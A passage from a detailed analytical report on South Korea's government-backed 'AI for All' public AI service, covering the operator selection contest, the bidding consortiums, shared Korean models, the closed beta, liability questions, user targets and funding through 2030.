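If so, the strength of a bidder's models mattered mostly for getting into the final. In an invented example, one finalist owns an app that millions of people already use. It scores 45 for convenience and users, 22 for quality and 12 for its contribution to the ecosystem, for a total of 79. The other finalist is a small company with a better product and more startups among its partners. It scores 30, 27 and 18 on the same criteria, and the full bonus of three brings its total to 78, so it loses by one point.

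### Credit for Korean models and Korean chips

박 reported from the July briefing that a larger share of Korean models would earn a higher score, but the published criteria have no separate line for this. It could fall under model competitiveness in the written review or ecosystem contribution in the presentation.

If the share of Korean models counted only in the written review, and bidders only had to pass that review, a bidder who promised 95 percent would have entered the final with no advantage over one who promised 80 percent.

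It is clearer where bidders earned credit for including a Korean chip maker, because Kim Myeong-seon tied that credit to the ecosystem criterion, which is worth 20 points in total. The number of points a chip maker could add is not public, and the same 20 points presumably had to cover everything else a bidder did for the industry. SK Telecom won without a chip maker, so the credit was not essential.

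### Three days, then 50 minutes each

The ministry told the bidders the results of the written review on 21 August, three days after the deadline. SK Telecom, KT, Kakao, ESTsoft and Genon passed, but MKD, a young company that makes generative AI for businesses, did not.

The five finalists presented at NIPA's offices in Seoul on 27 August, from 9 a.m. to about 5 p.m. Each had 25 minutes to present and 25 for questions, according to the on-site report by 안 and 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 발표평가 종료⋯이르면 28일 최종 사업자 공개 [현장]*. Kakao and ESTsoft went first, followed by KT, SK Telecom and Genon. The bidders showed videos of their prototypes, and some brought partners. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, came with KT.

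The result was public by 9:23 the next morning, about 16 hours after the last presentation. That is fast for a decision about a service the government intends to support until the end of 2030. The evaluators had seen the written bids and could judge from a video whether a service was pleasant to use, but they could learn little from it about how the service would cope with a million users or how often its agent would misread the rules for a benefit. They had to rely on the bidders' word for most of that, which probably helped companies that already ran large services.

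### Two operators or three

The ministry did not decide the number of operators in advance. Lee Jong-geun said at the briefing that the ministry would choose two companies if the evaluators found two that could do the job well, and three if three seemed appropriate. Bidders did not know whether third place would be enough, and reporters were still writing "two or three" on the day of the presentations.

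The choice mattered most to the runner-up, which would lose 128 of its 256 GPUs to a third operator under the split announced in July, while the winner would lose none.

The ministry does not appear to have explained why it chose three winners. One good reason is that two services remain if one fails or is late. Another is that the three winners reach people in fairly different ways. But every public office that opens its systems has to deal with one more company, and each service gets less support, which makes queues more likely. The scores are secret, so it is hard to judge from outside whether the third bid was good enough to justify a third winner.

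### Why six companies applied and not ten

Six bidders applied, though Lee had expected about ten, possibly more. He said most of the technology and platform companies the ministry had met were very interested, as were the companies in the foundation model project.

This is partly because likely rivals joined forces. On 9 August 박 reported that SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus, Naver Cloud, Kakao and ESTsoft were each recruiting partners for their own bids. Only ESTsoft's consortium had taken shape by then, two days before the original deadline. The extra week may therefore have greatly influenced who bid with whom.

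LG Uplus seems to have changed its plans late, or at least to have kept them quiet. On the day of the deadline, The Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Carriers and Kakao Join "AI for Everyone" Project Bid* reported that the company had applied with its own consortium, built around LG AI Research. The ministry's list later that day included no such bid and showed that LG Uplus, LG AI Research, LG Electronics and the IT services company LG CNS had all joined Kakao's.

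LG and Kakao were a sensible match, since LG had one of the strongest Korean models and a telephone network, and Kakao had the messaging app. Kakao and KT had both failed to win a place in the foundation model project, and 박 heard that both were staking a great deal on AI for All.

All four teams that were in the foundation model project until August were part of winning bids. SK Telecom led its own bid, LG AI Research joined Kakao's, and Upstage and Motif Technologies joined KT's. So the small number of bids doesn't mean the leading developers had lost interest.

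Naver Cloud did not take part, although Naver runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own model, HyperCLOVA X. The company said it had considered joining but preferred to concentrate on its existing AI business. Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, adds that Naver reportedly worried about the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models, and expected too little return on the investment. It already offers free AI services on its own platforms.

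Nam also suspects that Naver was afraid of losing again. Its elimination from the foundation model project in January had made investors doubt its AI, and a second defeat would have added to those doubts. That is speculation, but public contests do have the drawback that the best-known companies have the most to lose by entering.

Without Naver, the free service will not appear in an app that many people open every day. Nearly everyone uses Kakao's app, though, so the service can still reach nearly all of them. Naver's absence may hurt competition more than it hurts users, because the company had the products and experience to make the other bidders work harder.

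### What the six bidders offered

| Lead company | Partners | Main selling point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 19, including Liner, Shinhan Card, Tmap Mobility and Goodoc | Its own service, model and data centres, with an agent that carries out tasks | Chosen |
| KT | 16, including Upstage, Motif Technologies, Rebellions, Daum and EBS | An alliance of Korean AI companies, with the same AI in many existing services | Chosen |
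| Kakao | 14, including four LG companies, Shinhan Bank and Seoul National University Hospital | A messaging app that almost everyone already uses | Chosen |
| ESTsoft | 7, including Megazone, Wisenut, Polaris Office and the Korea Productivity Center | Experience with software for the general public | Lost after the presentation |
| Genon | None | A portal for AI services that was already running | Lost after the presentation |
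| MKD | None | An automation platform for businesses | Failed the written review |

SK Telecom described itself as "full-stack", meaning it has every layer from the data centre to the finished product. It already runs a public AI assistant, A.dot. Its partners cover health, payments, transport and tax, and it signed separate cooperation agreements with 11 more organisations. Its plans include an agent that gives information based on a person's check-ups, treatment and prescriptions, then finds a hospital and books the appointment, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. This could be one of the most useful and most sensitive functions in any of the bids.

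KT's bid relied more heavily on other companies. Upstage and Motif supply models, while Rebellions, Lablup and VESSL AI supply infrastructure technology. Daum, an Upstage subsidiary, brings a search portal. With so many partners, KT did not have to build everything itself by December, but 17 organisations have to agree on how the parts fit together.

Kakao's partners are strong in banking and in medicine, where they include Seoul National University Hospital and the medical AI company Lunit. Kakao also planned to release a light version of a telephone AI service with LG Uplus by the end of the year. Having a carrier in the consortium gave it much more to offer people who prefer to call.

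ESTsoft is best known for utility programs and the antivirus software Alyac. It said it expected a good result because its partners had enough experience in infrastructure, security and services for the public (남, 2026, *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*).

Genon (some English reports write "Xenon") had perhaps the most interesting argument, which was that it could convert its existing consumer portal, Xena, into the national service. It began planning Xena in 2025 with AI for All in mind and opened it in May 2026, two months before the call. This was a real advantage on such a tight schedule, but Genon would have had to attract nearly all its users from scratch, on its own.

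MKD's platform, Keural, answers questions and organises documents using a company's internal data. Kim Min-geun, who heads MKD, thought the product was close to what the program wanted. The ministry did not publish its reasons for rejecting the bid. But a tool that searches one company's files serves a different purpose from an agent that helps millions of people deal with public offices, and MKD had no partner to supply what its product lacked.

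### Shared models

The operators named several Korean models for their services, and some developers appear in more than one bid. The table follows Nam's list.

| Operator | Its own model | Models from its partners | Models from outside the consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | None named | Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | None named |
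| Kakao | Kanana | EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | None named |

SK Telecom thus plans to use models from developers in both rival consortiums. Only Motif 3 may require permission. SK Telecom would need it from a member of KT's team if the condition on the beta version still applies.

The lists include no foreign models. Operators may use one within the limits, but The Asia Business Daily reports that the government will not support that use, so a foreign model would cost them more and make their bids look worse.

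The services will share some of their models, so they will probably differ more in how people reach them and what their agents can do than in how well they answer ordinary questions. An industry source told 남 in August that convenience and reliability would decide the contest more than the models. Running several models together also makes the work harder, because an operator has to test each one, keep their answers consistent and decide which model gets which question. Some of that work has to be repeated when a developer releases a new version.

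### A choice without published reasons

On 28 August the ministry named SK Telecom, Kakao and KT as the winners and described what the evaluators had looked at. It did not explain why these three had beaten the other two finalists. It withheld the scores and the ranking at the applicants' request.

After the presentations, an employee of a partner company in one of the consortiums asked the waiting reporters, with a laugh, to find out who would come first.

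The companies' request is understandable after what happened to Naver. Potential customers could hold a published third place against KT or Kakao for a year. But the winners receive public support, and how much each gets this year depends on their ranking. The ministry could have published only the three winners' scores for each criterion. People would then know, for example, whether the evaluators thought the operator with the most users to serve also had the best plan for quality and safety.

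The government said it would immediately set up a working group with the operators and, at the same time, talk to other ministries about access to public data.

### Did the contest favour large companies?

All three winners are household names, and the bids from smaller companies all failed. None of the three losing bidders appears to have complained publicly about the result.

The criteria explain much of this. A company that already has tens of millions of customers can present a convincing plan for reaching users, and that plan and convenience were together worth up to 50 points in the presentation. If the bonus was for a company's own investment, it also helped large companies. A smaller bidder could recover some points on the ecosystem criterion, but the winners competed there too, by partnering with startups.

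This does not make the contest unfair. The ministry wanted a service for the whole country within four months of choosing the winners, and a good but little-known chatbot would not have met that aim. It also announced the main criteria early, so a company that disliked them could join a larger bid, as many did. The three winning consortiums include 52 companies and institutions, 49 of them partners of the lead bidders.

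The benefit to the partners is less certain. Money Today reports that the ministry has budgeted 10 billion won per consortium in 2027 to run and improve the service, apart from the cost of GPUs. The lead company and its partners have to agree on how to divide it. Equal shares would be 500 million won each in SK Telecom's consortium, about 590 million in KT's and 670 million in Kakao's. That might pay for a few engineers. For most partners, access to users must be worth more than the money, and the lead company controls that access.

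The losing bidders may get another chance. At the July briefing, Lee said it was not desirable to keep supporting a weak service just because the government had once selected it. If a service had far too few users, he said, the ministry should consider choosing a new company after an annual review. This was not yet a rule. A company like Genon would also struggle to stay ready for such an opening, because in the meantime it has to sell its own portal against three free, government-supported services.

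## Delivering the beta, the full launch and the years to 2030

The July briefing required future operators to sign agreements in early September, start a beta the same month, and launch the chatbot and the public-service agent for the whole population in December. The beta began in mid-October, and the full launch was due on 15 December.

### A beta in any form

Lee Jong-geun of the ministry told bidders that they could choose the form of the beta. Companies could open their services to the whole country in September if they were ready, or admit people in stages. Each would make its own plan and discuss it with the government, 안 reported. Lee mentioned no minimum number of testers, so a trial with 50 employees would apparently have met the rule.

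This made it easier to keep to a schedule that Lee admitted was tight. Lee thought the schedule was feasible because companies would build on existing models. That is a good argument for the chatbot, since SK Telecom already ran an AI assistant and Kakao had experience with several AI services in KakaoTalk. It is a weaker argument for the agent, because even a good model cannot order a certificate until a public office opens its system. At the end of September, SK Telecom was still discussing such access with the interior and health ministries.

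### From the kick-off to the closed beta

The ministry held a kick-off meeting with the three operators on 4 September. It does not appear to have announced when they signed their agreements. By then only KT still hoped to show anything in September. SK Telecom was aiming for October, after the Chuseok harvest holiday, and Kakao for mid-October, according to iNews24's questions and answers from the meeting.

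Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, expected the operators to begin with a closed beta and focus on safety tests. Kim said the government was being careful about safety and privacy because the services were new. So the ministry was not pressing for a public beta, although the July rules would have allowed one.

All three closed betas were due to begin on 16 October, and the government planned to inspect the services privately that day. Newsway reported that the first users would come from the consortiums' own companies and from public bodies. Six and a half weeks later, two weeks before the launch, 송 still described the beta as a trial for people involved in the services, so any wider access had not yet reached the general public.

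The operators held back most of the agent functions. The table is based mainly on their plans at the end of September, as set out by 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*, with some later additions.

| Operator | Planned for the October beta | Planned for December | Planned for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Chatbot with search | Chatbot, public-service agent and some agents that carry out tasks | More agents that carry out tasks |
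| KT | AI inside partners' services, with the exact functions not announced | Personal reminders, image and 3D generation | Help with farming and starting a business |
| Kakao | Basic chatbot | Basic agent functions | Specialist agents, for example in finance, from 2027 |

SK Telecom's most unusual function is an agent that makes phone calls. When asked to book a restaurant, it calls from the user's number, tells the owner it is an AI, and arranges the time and number of guests. It can also ask about parking or whether dogs are allowed. 김 reported that in mid-October SK Telecom was still developing the agent and looking into problems with identity checks, security and payment. One idea was to ask users for consent again before the agent books or pays for anything.

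Yoon Hyun-sang of SK Telecom said the company would rather launch quickly and improve the service in response to customers than spend a long time perfecting it. That seems sensible for restaurants, where a mistake might spoil an evening, but it would be riskier for benefit applications, where a mistake can cost someone months of payments.

KT's personal reminders are hard to test in two months. In the company's example, the AI tells a delivery worker that a vehicle inspection is due, finds a nearby test centre, helps with the booking and adds it to the calendar. To do this, it has to remember earlier conversations. If the worker sells the van in January and the AI keeps sending reminders about it, nobody will notice the error until well after the launch.

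Kakao has designed its service so that other companies can add to it. The screen people see is separate from the platform that runs the agents, so Kakao could later connect that platform to Government24, for example. By mid-October it had 15 organisations in its consortium and another 19 in a looser alliance. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, said the terms of the call made it difficult for companies with impaired capital (those whose losses had used up some of the money their shareholders paid in) to join a consortium. Many startups are in that position. The alliance lets them contribute anyway, but Kakao has to check that their agents do not read personal data without permission.

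### What the trial could and could not find

Neither the ministry nor the operators appear to have published the number of testers, the error rates or any faults from the beta, and no independent test of the three services seems to have come out by early December. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon's figure of 90 percent of paid foreign AI's performance was therefore almost the only public information about quality. A day after giving it, Bae made a slightly stronger claim, that the services would be on a par with those of global companies, according to The Korea Herald. People outside the trial could not check either statement.

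A closed beta can find many ordinary faults, but it is small and can miss rare ones. If 1,000 testers each ask 20 questions a day, they will ask 1.2 million over the 60 days from 16 October to the planned launch. If a million people then ask four questions each on the first day of the full service, the operator will receive 4 million, more than three times as many as in the whole trial. A mistake that happens once in a million questions might come up once or not at all during the beta, but would probably come up about four times on the first day.

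The daily load would also jump from 20,000 questions to 4 million. Operators can prepare by sending artificial traffic to their systems, but it is harder to imitate an 80-year-old who calls about a pension without knowing its official name. Employees of technology companies and public bodies are likely to phrase their questions clearly and know what an agent is.

Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the product, said Kakao wanted to use the trial to see whether people who tried the service came back, iNews24 reported. People who work for one of the partners are also poor subjects for that test, because they may come back as part of their job.

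At the cabinet meeting on 1 December, President Lee Jae Myung suggested that the public could become testers who cheer the service on and help to build it, much as fans had helped to make the band BTS. Even after a closed beta, the first weeks of public use will be a test. Most companies would launch a chatbot this way. For the public-service agent, it would be safer to let everyone ask about benefits immediately but let only a few thousand people file applications at first. The results could then be compared with the offices' decisions before everyone is allowed to file.

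### One name, three services

On 2 December the ministry confirmed that the operators would launch on the same day under a common brand. In September it had been considering a shared marketplace or entry point and a public contest for the name. In the end all three operators preferred AI for All, the program's existing name. 김 reported that every screen will show it next to the operator's own name for the service. Kim Kyung-man expected that people would have to register with each service separately.

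최 and 윤 wrote in late November that the operators expect to begin mainly with chatbots. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) mentions help with government services, including tax. The operators can probably meet the deadline if guidance and a few certificates are enough to fulfil the July requirement for a public-service agent, but almost certainly not if the agent has to check eligibility and file applications across many offices.

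The common name may also mislead people about who is responsible for the services. Kim Jang-kyum, a member of the opposition People Power Party, raised this with Bae at a parliamentary audit on 23 October. Kim described an older person who asks how to claim the basic pension and gets a wrong answer. He argued that people may expect the state to compensate them because the government leads the program. But the National Assembly Research Service, which advises members of parliament, had concluded that the state could hardly do so directly, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*.

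Kim also thought that a service built by many companies with several models made it unclear who was at fault. Bae answered that one operator provides a service however many models it uses, and promised to clarify how responsibility is divided among the companies. That helps the pensioner, who should not have to find out whether the mistake came from Kakao's model or LG's, but it does not cover mistakes caused by out-of-date information from a public office. Kim asked the ministry to send parliament a plan, but the ministry had apparently not published one by early December.

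### How the government will judge the services

Lee Jong-geun said in July that the performance users notice matters more than technical benchmarks, and that the number of users might settle the question. This is a reasonable view, because a model can score well on benchmarks and still give a tedious answer about a housing grant, and companies can train their models for well-known tests.

At the kick-off meeting, SK Telecom and Kakao each targeted five million monthly active users (people who use a service at least once in a month) by the end of the year, and KT targeted about five million. The three targets add up to about 15 million, three times the figure Han and Shin gave for the program. 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*, reported a goal of at least 10 million for the whole project. Part of the difference may come from double counting. If the same five million people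 used all three services in a month, every operator would reach its target, but the program would have only five million users.

With a launch on 15 December, the operators have 17 days to reach about 5 million users each, or about 294,000 new users a day. This is quite possible for Kakao, which would only need one in ten KakaoTalk users to open the service once. KT's Lee Jin-hyung said the company did not want to recruit users too aggressively, though it was preparing its systems for 20 million people.

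Meeting the targets could strain the operators' computing capacity. Suppose they had 15 million monthly users between them, and one in six used their services on the same day. By the ministry's ratio of 5,000 daily users per chip, that would take up almost all the capacity of the borrowed GPUs. The operators would have to serve any additional users that day with their own chips.

Monthly users are also a poor measure of a service's quality. Suppose five million people open one service out of curiosity in January and never return, while one million people use another on 20 days that month. The first has five times as many monthly users, but the second has four times as many visits and has clearly done more for its users. Kakao's plan to look at return visits is better in this respect, even if the closed beta was not a good place to start.

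The ministry seems to have something similar in mind. Kim Kyung-man said that by about March 2027 it would be able to see how much and how actively people used each service, and that it would probably divide the GPU money according to actual use. This should reward an operator whose users come back, but it might also reward an inefficient agent. An agent that needs fifteen messages to get someone a certificate will record more use than one that needs three. For the public-service agent, it would be better to count the certificates people received and the applications offices accepted.

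The operators will also need a common way of counting users, because money depends on the result. SK Telecom's users can call without an account, a whole family may share KT's service on one television, and someone comparing air conditioners on Danawa may use KT's AI without thinking of it as AI for All. Depending on the method, KT could count a family of four as one user or four, and could include or exclude the Danawa customer.

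### Whether an operator could lose its place

Lee's idea of reviewing operators yearly and replacing any that had far too few users does not seem to have become a binding rule by early December. The ministry has published no minimum number of users or notice period. At the kick-off, Kim Kyung-man said the ministry wanted the consortiums to cooperate as well as compete, and to grow steadily together, which suggests it was in no hurry to drop one of them.

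The GPU money may have a similar effect without a formal replacement. If the government divided 2,000 chips in proportion to daily users, and the three services had six million, three million and one million, they would get 1,200, 600 and 200 chips. At the ministry's ratio, 200 chips are just enough for the smallest operator's one million users, leaving none for new ones. To catch up, it would have to pay for extra capacity itself before it had the users to justify the expense.

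A service with few users can still be good. If one operator used phone calls to reach 500,000 older people who had never used AI, it would have done more to narrow the digital divide than a rival with three million users who already had ChatGPT. A fair review would have to consider who the users are and whether they have a good alternative.

Replacing an operator would also take time. The ministry allowed 155 days between the call and the planned launch. If it removed an operator at the end of December and held a similar contest, the replacement's service might not open until June.

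The published descriptions of the rules do not cover what would happen to users in the meantime. Operators store the data, and people will probably have separate accounts, so someone who had used KT's service for a year could not simply carry on with Kakao's. Kakao would not know about the inspection reminder or the conversations behind it. KT could not just hand these over, because the user had given them to KT and might not want another company to have them.

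An operator that lost its place might keep its service open as an ordinary commercial product. Users would keep their history but could lose the guarantee of free, unlimited access. If the operator closed the service, a benefit application could be left unfinished, with the office still waiting for a document the agent was due to send. The agreements could deal with most of these problems by requiring the operator to give several months' notice, let users download or delete their data, and finish any applications it had started. The ministry does not appear to have published the agreements, so they may already contain such terms.

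### Five years, but money for one at a time

In August, *통신3사에 카카오·이스트소프트까지···'모두의 AI' 출사표* (박, 2026) repeated a July report by 김 of Newsway that government support would last five years. The support would run to the end of 2030 if 2026 counts as the first year, or until December 2031 if the five years begin with the public launch. The 2030 date is more likely because the state lends the operators GPUs in 2026 and Korean budgets follow the calendar year.

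This is only the planned length. Parliament has passed budgets only up to 2027, so support from 2028 to 2030 still depends on later votes. The national AI action plan runs from 2026 to 2028, but it covers the government's wider AI policy and does not show that anyone has set aside money for AI for All in 2028.

The government plans to add its own public AI services gradually, and Bae expects them to reach their finished form only towards the end of 2027. The approved money therefore covers the period when the operators are still building. If the program keeps to both timetables, people would have the finished services for about three years before its five years end. Parliament has not yet approved money for any of those three years.
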